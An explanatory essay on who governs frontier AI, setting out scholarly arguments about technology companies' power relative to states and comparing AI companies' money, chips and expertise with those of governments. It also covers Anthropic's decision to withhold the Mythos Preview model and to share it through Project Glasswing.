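# Who governs frontier AI: the power of AI companies compared with that of states

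## The claim that technology companies rival states

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write, program, reason about science and carry out long tasks on a computer. Private companies build nearly all of them. The best-known companies are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), and China has several, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Training and running the models requires large numbers of specialised chips and the data centres that house them, together called compute. Some AI companies own their compute, and others rent it from cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft.

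Some capabilities of frontier AI models affect national security. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, can help to defend a power grid or to attack one. A private company can decide whether to release such a model, to whom and on what terms. Does the company govern frontier AI, or does its home state, the state whose law and force reach its headquarters, staff and main assets?

Many writers say that technology companies now hold power comparable to that of states. Adam Segal makes the claim cautiously in *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He thinks the companies' reach is becoming comparable to that of countries "in some respects", and he leaves open who should govern AI. Other writers make much stronger claims.

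### Bremmer's technopolar world

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, published the essay "The Technopolar Moment" in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021. Scholars of international relations call the world unipolar, bipolar or multipolar according to how many great powers it contains. Bremmer uses "technopolar" to describe a world in which technology companies also count as powers.

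The main example in Bremmer's essay was the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook and Twitter removed Donald Trump from their platforms, several payment companies dropped him, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network that the rioters had used. No government told them to. *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, Bremmer's short summary of the essay, concluded that such companies hold sovereignty over digital space and are geopolitical actors in their own right. Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023) says they have an edge over states because they control a digital realm that governments, whose power is mostly physical, do not, and because they supply much of the infrastructure on which economies and governments run.

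Bremmer sorted technology companies into globalists, who want states to leave them alone; nationalists, who serve their home state; and techno-utopians, whose founders expect to outgrow the state. He also conceded that corporations exist because state law creates them, and that their servers, money and staff sit on territory that states control, so governments have power over them. The 2021 thesis is therefore weaker than its vocabulary of sovereignty suggests, and much of it depends on whether governments will use that power.

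The 2021 essay was mostly about social networks, app stores and cloud services. Two years later, Bremmer applied the argument to AI in *The AI power paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023), written with Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the company Inflection AI. They argued that outside China a handful of companies control what AI models can do and who can use them, how and where, and that these companies alone understand most of what they are building. This claim differs from the one about Facebook because an AI company makes something that states want for their own armies and economies, whereas a social network governs a space that its users enter. Bremmer and Suleyman forecast that for the next few years the decisions of a few businesses would largely determine the course of AI, whatever Brussels or Washington did.

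From this they concluded that governments should bring the companies to international summits and have them sign any agreements on AI, without giving them the rights of states. One of the two led a company that might have taken such a seat, and so had a possible interest in the proposal. They also admitted that the companies' lead might not last, since cheap and open models could spread the technology among many smaller players. In that case, neither the leading companies nor governments would control it.

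In 2021 Bremmer described three possible futures: companies free themselves from states and run a global digital order, states reassert themselves in a technological cold war, or companies replace states as providers of public goods. By 2025 he had changed his mind. In *The Technopolar Paradox*, Bremmer (2025) wrote that none of these futures had arrived. He saw instead a split between a United States where company owners increasingly shape national policy and a China where the Communist Party controls the companies. His explanation was partly economic. The early internet platforms grew up with little help from government, but AI, aerospace and biotechnology need state backing to reach scale, and rivalry with China raised the rewards for being close to Washington. So some of the techno-utopians stopped trying to escape the state and began trying to capture it. Bremmer titled his own summary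 of the argument *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*.

Most of the evidence for capture concerned Elon Musk, who owns xAI and the rocket company SpaceX. He spent nearly $300 million on the 2024 US elections and then ran the Department of Government Efficiency, with access to federal data and influence over agencies that regulate his businesses. Bremmer's essay appeared in mid-May 2025. Musk had left the government by the end of the month, as Erin Lockwood recounts in *Oligarchic sovereignty*, a forum of short essays by Atal, Taggart and colleagues (2025). A public feud with President Trump followed in early June. Bremmer had warned that the alliance might fray, so the break doesn't refute him. But it suggests that Musk's influence depended on the president's goodwill, and so was a use of state power rather than a rival to it.

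The thesis has also narrowed geographically. In 2021 Bremmer put Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent alongside Amazon and Google, in a passage that his critic Daniel Drezner quotes in *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing*. In 2023 he and Suleyman conceded that China might be an exception. By 2025 he was describing Beijing's control of its technology sector as total. The thesis now covers only American companies and the countries that depend on them.

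### Chesterman's "Silicon Sovereigns"

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, comes to a similar diagnosis from international law. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2026) thinks the divide between public and private may matter more than the divides between East and West or North and South that writers on AI politics tend to use. The machine-learning research behind systems like ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities, but by 2022 industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. He describes the problem of control as a mismatch between interest and leverage, because the users who have an interest in restraining the companies have no leverage over them, and the companies have no interest in restraining themselves at the expense of their profits.

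His historical comparison is the East India Company, which by his account controlled half of global trade in the early nineteenth century and had its own army. He says today's companies lack that economic and military weight, though their cultural and political influence is arguably greater. The Company is a strange choice for an argument about the decline of states, because a state took away its power even though it had far more force than any AI company has. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the British Parliament passed an act that dissolved the Company and transferred its territories, armies and administration to the Crown.

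Chesterman tells this story himself and thinks something like it could happen again, but he complains that governments are unwilling to try because they fear slowing innovation or falling behind a rival. His case, like Bremmer's in 2021, therefore rests more on governments' willingness to act than on their ability. Unwillingness is still serious, because a power that governments won't use doesn't restrain companies, but it calls for different evidence.

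### Strange, and the reply from Farrell and Newman

The idea behind this claim dates back at least to 1996, when Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, argued in *The Retreat of the State* that markets had become the masters of governments on many crucial issues, reversing the earlier relationship. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) applies her argument to AI companies and lists the causes she gave: privatisation, the move of manufacturing abroad and corporate tax avoidance, all helped by technology. Strange is also the scholar most associated with structural power, the ability to set the conditions under which others must act, without giving them orders. The concept fits technology companies well, because a company that decides which uses of its model to permit constrains every business and ministry that builds on the model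 without commanding any of them.

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, two American political scientists, start from the same facts and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Large networks tend to grow unevenly, so a few hubs end up with far more connections than everyone else, even though globalisation was supposed to scatter power among private firms. Each hub is located in a state that has authority over it. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), they argue that a state can turn a network into a weapon if it has both jurisdiction over the hubs and the domestic institutions to give them orders. The state can then make a hub hand over information about everyone who passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or have the hub shut an adversary out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

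They tested this on two networks. In financial messaging, the system through which banks tell one another about transfers, the United States and its allies had both the jurisdiction and the institutions to monitor the network and exclude others from it. On the internet, the United States could monitor without anyone's consent, but it could not make companies cut other countries off because it lacked the domestic institutions to demand it. This difference matters for AI because a state that has the companies on its soil also needs a law or an agency that can tell them what to do.

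Bremmer attributes the power that comes from owning a hub to the company, while Farrell and Newman would attribute it to whichever state can give the company orders. Both can be right, depending on which state is dealing with the company. To a ministry in a small country whose services run on an American cloud, the company is powerful, and Segal thinks companies could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over tax or regulation. To the US government, the same company may be a tool. Other governments have tools of this kind too. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, a piece in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, Farrell reports his and Newman's later view that the United States must adjust to a world in which others also hold chokepoints, and cites China's control of rare earths.

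### What kind of power?

Much of the disagreement over whether technology companies rival states comes from using "power" to mean several things. Economic power is the ability to get what one wants by paying for it, or by refusing to pay. AI companies have a lot of it, as their hiring shows: about a fifth of new PhDs in AI went into industry two decades ago, and about 70 per cent do now, according to the 2025 working paper version of Chesterman's *Silicon Sovereigns*. Coercive power is the ability to compel by law or force, and no AI company has it over a government. The US government used it when it restricted exports of advanced chips to China, telling companies what they could not sell and to whom. Drezner points out that the controls went ahead even though they hurt firms such as Apple and Intel.

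Structural power lies between the two, and it is where the claim that companies rival states is strongest. Segal suggests that the leading AI companies could set technical and safety standards that pre-empt whatever governments later try to write. Alina Utrata, in the forum by Atal and colleagues, describes a more direct form that she and others call infrastructural power, which is control of a computer system on which a state depends. The owner of such a system can turn it off without having to persuade an official, as a lobbyist must.

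Her example is Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which Ukraine's army came to rely on after the Russian invasion of 2022. Utrata writes that Musk disabled access to stop a Ukrainian operation, whereas Bremmer writes that he refused a request to extend coverage to Crimea. Bremmer's version makes a weaker case for state-like power, because refusing a new service is milder than withdrawing an existing one. In both versions, however, a private owner blocked a military operation, and Bremmer writes that the Pentagon failed to persuade him to change his mind. The effect comes close to coercion, although no law or force was behind it.

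Having power is also different from having legitimacy, which is an accepted right to decide. A company that withholds a model from the public is exercising power. Legitimacy was at issue in early 2026, when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the limits the company had placed on military use of its models. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, objected that Anthropic does not get to "make the rules", because Congress does. That objection can carry weight even for someone who thinks Anthropic's limits are wise. Bremmer and Suleyman also accept that technology companies draw no legitimacy from a social contract or from democracy.

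Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences for it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was formally accountable to the board of the non-profit that controlled the company. The board dismissed him in November 2023, but within days he was back and the company had a new board. States can also be unaccountable, sometimes more so than companies. Bremmer's main worry in 2025 was that the American and Chinese systems were becoming alike in how little they answer to the public.

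### The sceptics

Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts University, answered the original thesis in 2022 with examples from a year of news. China's government would rather have seen TikTok shut down than let an American firm buy its algorithm. Musk needed Saudi money to buy Twitter, and when a European commissioner reminded him after the sale that the company would have to follow EU rules, he didn't reply. He had publicly backed those rules a few months earlier. Drezner wrote that capital often depends on the state, the reverse of what Marxists like to say. In the 2025 forum he added that none of the ten largest companies by market value in 1980 was still in the top ten in 2025, and only one from the 2000 list was. Eight of the ten largest national economies of 1980 were still in the top ten, as were all ten from 2000. This is good evidence that companies are less durable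 than states. It is weaker evidence about how much a company can do while it is on top, and a few years there may be enough to matter if the technology moves quickly.

The more basic objection is that companies have no armies, courts or territory. Stephen Walt, a Harvard professor of international relations, made it in a 2021 article excerpted in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021). States control the legitimate use of force, and they grant companies the privileges that make them companies, such as limited liability. The Chinese manufacturer Huawei suddenly could not get chips because a government had decided to block the sales. Some technology founders would like territory of their own, but their record so far tends to support Walt. Atal and colleagues recall that Nevada's governor proposed in 2021 to let companies with enough land and a billion dollars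 to invest run their own courts and levy their own taxes, but soon backed down. The founder of Praxis, a venture that hopes to build a new kind of state, went to Greenland to try to buy it, but it was not for sale.

In *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*, Kristina Daugirdas (2026), a law professor at the University of Michigan, makes the most careful case that corporations are not the new sovereigns. She is explicit that she means who is "really calling the shots", not who holds formal title. She argues that private actors take part in global governance when states let them, and that states can shut them out again. After more than a hundred countries had adopted accounting standards written by a private body, critics objected to its lack of public accountability, and it ended up under a monitoring board that states control. In 2021 Beijing wiped about a trillion dollars off the value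 of China's technology companies, partly to crush a rival centre of power.

Her argument works best for activities that need a state's permission, such as writing a treaty or setting an official standard. A company can train a model and put it on the internet without a seat at an international organisation. A government can still forbid this, but it has to notice in time and act, which is harder than withholding permission.

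### Three claims to test

The statement that AI companies rival states combines three claims, and writers on both sides often use evidence for one to support another.

One version of the claim is that companies match states in money, chips and people who understand the technology. Testing this means counting those resources and keeping track of who owns them. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing performance in clusters of AI chips, and China 15 per cent. These are national totals, so if a private company owns a cluster, its chips can be counted as American strength in one table and as corporate strength in another.

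Another argument for the claim is that companies make decisions of public importance that states do not make, such as removing Trump from social media. Other decisions count as examples only if no government ordered them, approved them or had a hand in them. Even then, the government may have chosen not to intervene. Bremmer himself calls the companies' takeover of state functions partly a policy choice.

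The last claim is that states cannot overrule the companies. Whether this is true largely depends on which state is meant and what "cannot" means. Lockwood reports that in 2025 the US ambassador to the Gambia pressed a minister there to license Starlink under the threat of cuts to American aid, so the company had a powerful state behind it. But Cameroon, Namibia and South Africa had all restricted Starlink the year before, and none of them is a great power. A government may lack the legal authority to overrule a company, or may not understand the technology well enough to know when it should. It may also have both the authority and the knowledge but be unwilling to accept the consequences. The strongest evidence for the claim would be a case in which a company's home government had the legal authority to overrule it, tried to do so, and failed.

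## Money, chips and expertise: measuring companies against governments

Writers often convey the size of AI companies by comparing their market value with a country's GDP. In June 2026 Steven Boykey Sidley, a columnist for the South African news site Daily Maverick, wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) were together worth nearly $4 trillion, about the size of India's GDP. The figures are about right, but market value and GDP measure different things.

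A company's market value is the price of all its shares. It reflects the profit investors expect in every future year, marked down because the money will come late and may not come at all. GDP is the value added in a country in one year, or what people and businesses produce minus what they use up in producing it. Comparing the two therefore means comparing a price based on many years of expected profit with a single year of value added.

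Market value can also change sharply while output stays the same. In late October 2026 some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. The company went public in November at a price that again implied $1.5 trillion. Its shares rose by more than a third on the first day of trading, taking its value back to around $2 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. GDP doesn't change that quickly outside wars and collapses. A company also can't spend its market value, because the shares belong to investors. Anthropic received about $79.4 billion from the sale, or 5 per cent of the $1.5 trillion.

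### One company and one country

It is fairer to compare a company's annual flows of money with a state's. Anthropic is the easiest AI company to use because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares. Portugal, with fewer than 11 million people, can serve as the mid-sized state. Its GDP is about $350 billion a year, of which the government collects about 35 per cent in taxes and social contributions and invests about 3 per cent.

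The Anthropic figures below are for the third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four. Because the company was growing so fast, this makes it look larger than a full year's figures would. Its revenue over the previous twelve months was only about $35 billion.

A company's value added, the counterpart of a country's GDP, is its revenue minus what it bought from other firms to earn that revenue. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue for the quarter was $17 billion. Computing and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. Partner fees and marketing took about 19 per cent of revenue in the first half of the year, based on figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and the same share of third-quarter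 revenue would be $3.2 billion. That leaves $3.9 billion before subtracting smaller purchases such as legal advice and office rent.

Adding what the company paid its staff to what it kept should give roughly the same answer. Anthropic made an operating loss of $0.6 billion for the quarter. That was after spending $2 billion to match employees' charitable donations, which should be added back because a gift isn't a cost of production. Stock-based pay was about $1.1 billion, judging by the gap between the company's ordinary and adjusted results. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* puts the headcount at about 5,300. If cash pay averages $500,000 a year, which is a guess, that adds another $0.7 billion. The total is $3.2 billion, so Anthropic's value added was probably between $3 billion and $4 billion for the quarter, or about $15 billion a year.

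National statisticians would get a higher figure because they treat research that a firm does for its own use as investment, which counts towards its output. Tom's Hardware estimated that at least two-thirds of the compute bill in the first half went on training, research and internal use. If that share held, counting research this way would add perhaps $30 billion a year, including researchers' pay.

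A company's revenue and a government's tax revenue are simpler to compare. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $68 billion a year, while Portugal's government takes in about $120 billion. Neither can spend much of it freely, because more than half of Anthropic's revenue goes to compute and most of Portugal's taxes go to pensions, health care and public wages.

The last pair is capital spending, meaning spending on assets that last for years, and public investment. Anthropic rents most of its equipment, so it owns few such assets. At the end of June, all but $15.7 billion of its $147.4 billion in total assets was cash and short-term investments, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. The nearest substitute for its capital spending is its compute spending, either the total or only the estimated part that goes on research.

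| Yearly flow | Anthropic (estimate) | Portugal (rounded) | Anthropic relative to Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added / GDP | $15 billion; $45 billion if research counts as investment | $350 billion | 4% or 13% |
| Revenue / tax revenue | $68 billion | $120 billion | a little over half |
| Compute spending / public investment | $26 billion (research only) to $40 billion | $10 billion | about three to four times |

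Anthropic is small as an economy, but it invests more than the Portuguese state. It also puts the money into one technology, while Portugal's $10 billion has to cover roads, railways, schools and hospitals. The gap will probably widen. The Tribune reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of computing and infrastructure, half of it due before December 2030. That half comes to over $100 billion a year, nearly as much as the Portuguese government collects in total.

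But Anthropic's home state is the United States, not Portugal. The US federal government collects more than $5 trillion a year, over seventy times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. No AI company based in the United States or China comes close to its home state in general resources. Any advantage the companies have must lie in the particular things that frontier AI requires.

### Private and public money for AI

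The gap between companies and governments is widest in funding for AI. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025. The US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI grants and contracts from 2013 to 2024. Its highest annual spending was about $5.9 billion, in 2024. Private investment the following year was nearly fifty times that amount.

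The public total comes from open spending records, so it misses classified work and probably understates what the armed forces and intelligence agencies spend. Private investment also pays for much besides research, including sales and the cost of serving customers. A closer comparison is with the $5.9 billion that Tom's Hardware estimates Anthropic spent on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. That is as much as the US government spent on all its publicly recorded AI grants and contracts in 2024.

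European governments spend less. Stanford HAI found about $3.7 billion of public AI contracts in the European countries it tracked over the same twelve years, including $1.6 billion in the United Kingdom, $505 million in Germany and $320 million in France. These figures leave out research grants, which make up most of the American total, so they overstate how far Europe is behind. They also often record a contract's maximum value rather than what the government paid.

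### Who owns the chips

Researchers measure compute in H100-equivalents, which express every AI chip as a multiple of the H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of all compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and chips it designed itself make up about three-quarters of that share.

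Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle mainly rent out their chips to others, while Google and Meta both own chips and train frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each company was using in December 2025, whoever owned the chips: about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.6 million for xAI. The margins of error are wide, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be between 1 million and 2.5 million.

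These add up to about 6 million, and Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million, so the five leading developers were using a little over a third of the world's AI compute. The rest does other work, such as running advertising systems and serving cloud customers. When a government negotiates with OpenAI or Anthropic about compute, a third party with its own interests usually owns the chips.

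Governments have built AI supercomputers too. Stanford HAI counted 85 public or public-private machines in China by 2025, 44 in Europe and Central Asia, and 41 in North America, but these counts do not measure the machines' size. JUPITER, the EU's flagship supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using about fifty times as much computing power as JUPITER, and more than two hundred times as much as Britain's Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 such chips.

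In the United States, a pilot programme called the National AI Research Resource gives academics time on computers that agencies and companies contribute. In 2025, the Department of Energy announced a much larger machine, Solstice. Its planned 100,000 Nvidia chips, which are newer than the H100, would have the computing power of perhaps 230,000 H100s, about a fifth of what Anthropic was already using. The EU plans "gigafactories" of a similar size.

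Like OpenAI, a government can rent chips from a cloud provider instead of owning them, but changing provider can be difficult. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on national control over AI, says that a public service may have to rewrite its software, move large stores of data, replace its security systems and retrain its staff. A state can have full legal authority over such a service and still be unable to change provider without interrupting it.

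### Models and the people who make them

Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, industry made 87, universities made one and the two groups made five together, according to Stanford HAI. The remaining two came from other kinds of organisation, and the data has no separate category for governments. OpenAI released 19 of the models, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. Epoch AI selects the models by hand, using criteria such as technical advance and citations, so the exact shares depend on its judgement, but no plausible change of criteria would put universities ahead of industry.

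Ten years ago an official could learn how the best systems worked by reading the papers about them. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts such as the size of their leading models. To understand these systems, an official now needs either access to the company or help from people who have built something similar.

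Governments have trouble hiring such people. Anthropic recorded $2.2 billion of stock-based pay in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Even divided among its larger September staff, that comes to more than $400,000 each for six months, on top of salary. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops just short of $200,000 a year. The UK's AI Security Institute, probably the best-resourced government body of its kind, had a budget of about £66 million in 2025 and advertised technical posts at up to £145,000.

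The institute can still do useful work at that scale, since testing a model costs far less than training one, and some researchers will take a pay cut for a public job. Governments also have technical staff elsewhere. The US National Security Agency is a major employer of mathematicians, and the Department of Energy's laboratories run some of the world's fastest computers. Tran argues more generally that regulators may have strong legal powers but too few qualified people to use them. This seems true of most governments on frontier AI, and in principle they could hire the people they need for a tiny fraction of what the companies spend on chips.

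### Manhattan, Apollo and ARPANET

The US government spent about 0.4 per cent of GDP on the Manhattan Project in its peak year, and about the same share on the Apollo programme at its peak in the 1960s. By Stanford HAI's count, US public spending on AI in 2024 was about 0.02 per cent of GDP, a twentieth of that share.

The private build-out is far larger than either project. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the biggest data-centre owners will spend $770 billion on capital investment in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. The 2026 figure equals about 2.5 per cent of US GDP, six times the Manhattan Project's peak share, although some of the money goes abroad and not all of it is for AI.

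Individual AI companies look smaller by this measure. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $40 billion a year in the third quarter. If the United States gave AI the share of GDP that it once gave Apollo, it would spend about $125 billion a year, more than the two companies' compute spending combined. The US government could therefore afford to build frontier AI, but it has so far chosen to leave that to companies.

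ARPANET, the US Defense Department network from which the internet grew, suggests that a government can shape a technology with very little money if it starts early. The network linked its first four university computers in 1969 and at first cost a few million dollars a year, a negligible share of GDP. Yet *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* (Kim, 2026) describes how, for two decades, public agencies set the research agenda and the technical rules, and private firms worked within that design. With AI, the commercial promise was visible early and a few companies already had the data, staff and computers, so they built the foundations themselves.

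Kim concludes that governments have lost influence over the technology and can no longer see where it is going. Money spent now can buy chips and hire staff, but it can't give a government a part in the early design. Kim also points to a cheaper remedy, which governments used when genetically modified crops appeared in the 1990s. Instead of building rival laboratories, they set the conditions under which the crops could enter the food supply.

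### How secure the companies' resources are

One reply to these figures is that the companies' wealth is fragile because it depends on borrowed money, a few chip suppliers and investors who could change their minds.

The claim that Anthropic lives on borrowed money is weak when applied to its present operations. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Investors held notes that they could exchange for shares, which became worth more as the company's value rose, and accounting rules record that increase as a loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion, and that it took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026.

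It is stronger against the company's plans. Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line, according to Nolan. The money from the share sale brings that to about $226 billion, half of what it has promised to spend on compute by the end of 2030. Anthropic must get the rest from customers or new investors, and it can't cancel many of the contracts, as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* notes. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals would cost $103 billion a year once the equipment arrives, about one and a half times Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Revenue grew by 47 per cent in that quarter, down from 144 per cent in the one before. Two more quarters like the third would close the gap between revenue and the cost of those deals, but a year of flat sales would leave the company in serious trouble.

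AI companies depend on a small number of suppliers. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly every leading AI chip, including those that Google designs. No AI company can replace TSMC within a few years at any price, and governments can regulate these suppliers through measures such as export controls. Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic with compute and fund it. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in the company and Google has committed up to $40 billion, while Anthropic has promised to spend more than $110 billion with each of them. If either lost confidence in Anthropic, the company could lose an investor and a source of compute at the same time.

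In the autumn of 2026, investors' worries about debt-funded spending on data centres set off a worldwide fall in technology shares. Krudy (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* that Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, called Anthropic's opening valuation "too rich for our tastes". Governments depend on lenders too, but a government in difficulty can raise taxes, whereas a company has to persuade someone to pay. That makes a state's resources more durable, which fits Drezner's finding that large economies keep their rank for decades while large companies mostly don't.

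However, a crash would not necessarily shift the balance towards governments. The chips, data centres and engineers would still be there. Unless a government bought the chips and data centres, the most likely buyers would be companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which have large profits from other businesses and already own much of the hardware. OpenAI or Anthropic might lose its independence, and fewer companies could control the AI compute in private ownership.

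## Decisions of public importance that companies make

A company far poorer than its home state can still make decisions that affect the public as much as a law does. Chesterman (2026) writes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that a few companies decide what frontier AI to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it.

Claude Mythos Preview illustrates these decisions. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, the company declined to release it to the public because of its skill at hacking. The table below covers the steps from planning a model to using it, as they stood in April 2026, and excludes emergency powers. Internal deployment means a company's own use of a model it has not released.

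| Step | Who decides | Who outside learns of it | Who outside could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The company | Investors and compute suppliers; the EU, for large models meant for its market | A supplier that refuses to provide compute |
| Internal deployment | The company | California, through summaries of risk assessments | No regulator with a specific power to do so |
| Safety tests | The company, against its own thresholds | Evaluators it invites; later, readers of what it publishes | Nobody (evaluators can warn) |
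| Release or delay | The company | Everyone, once the company announces it | No US regulator; the EU, in its own market, from August 2026 |
| Choice of customers | The company | The customers, and any officials the company briefs | The US government, through export controls |
| Limits on use | The company | The customers | Nobody, though a customer can refuse the terms |

### Before release

AI companies do not need approval from any US agency for a training run. President Biden's 2023 executive order required them to report their largest runs, but the Trump administration rescinded it, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*. If the federal government knows little about training runs, that is partly because it chose to end this requirement.

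A model can do important work before the public knows it exists. Anthropic spent several weeks using Mythos Preview to search for software flaws before announcing it, and many of its partners had also used it for weeks. OpenAI now requires one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before it goes to customers. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal advisory group may review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Everyone involved in these decisions belongs to OpenAI or to the foundation that controls it.

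The reviewers judge a model partly against thresholds, which are levels of capability, written down in advance, at which the company promises stronger safeguards or a halt. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In August 2026 OpenAI's models were reaching that level, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, and announced that it would rewrite the framework.

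The pause suggests that company-written thresholds have some force, but the rewriting shows how much that force depends on the company. Nobody outside OpenAI has to agree to the new version, though changing the rule needn't be a sign of bad faith, since a rule from 2025 may well fit the models of 2026 badly. The company's definitions also don't have to match the law's. OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, where it says that its own framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

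Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview presents the decision to withhold the model as a judgement about what hackers could do with it, and doesn't mention a threshold.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which is known for its security. It would have let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine by connecting to it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of a machine. The maintainers of both systems had fixed these flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

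Whoever gets such a model first can repair their own software or attack someone else's. Anthropic gave it to defenders through Project Glasswing. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

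Amazon and Google, both on the list, also fund Anthropic. This is a conflict of interest, but it probably didn't change the outcome, because almost any sensible list would include the companies behind the most widely used browsers, phones and cloud services. The bigger problem was that all eleven launch partners have their headquarters in the United States, so organisations elsewhere had to wait, even though the flaws were in software used worldwide.

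Project Glasswing has since grown into something like a licensing system. In October 2026 Anthropic opened three tiers of access, through which security teams can apply to use its most capable models with fewer of the filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic sets the criteria and decides who meets them. A public licensing authority would normally have to justify a refusal and allow an appeal, but Anthropic has no general duty to do either. The arrangement also depends on the company's own security, and within weeks of the April announcement there were reports that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos.

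The Just Security article argues that no regulator could have required Anthropic to hold the model back, and that no government could have stopped the company from releasing it. The first claim seems right. California and New York had passed laws on frontier AI, but these require disclosure and don't let a regulator halt a release. Anthropic had been discussing the model with US officials, but there is no sign that they ordered the restriction.

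The second half soon proved too strong as applied to the United States. *ENISA and Anthropic Meet Amid Growing AI Trade Tensions* (Miller, 2026) reports that in June the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic complied by disabling them globally. The French AI and Digital Council, which dates the suspension to 12 June, described it as the arrival of the "kill switch" Europeans had been worried about.

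So the US government could cut off a model when it wanted to, because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. If the company had published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone could have kept a copy and the order would have come too late. In April, no government had a regular procedure for deciding whether a model like Mythos Preview should be released. Anthropic made the decision because no one else was in a position to, and the US government left the decision to the company.

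### Europe asks for access

The EU did not have access to Mythos and had no way to order its release. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access. Their banks and public services relied on software in which Mythos had found flaws, and no European institution could see the findings. By May the European Commission had been requesting access for weeks without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Anthropic also declined an invitation to a hearing at the European Parliament, citing short notice.

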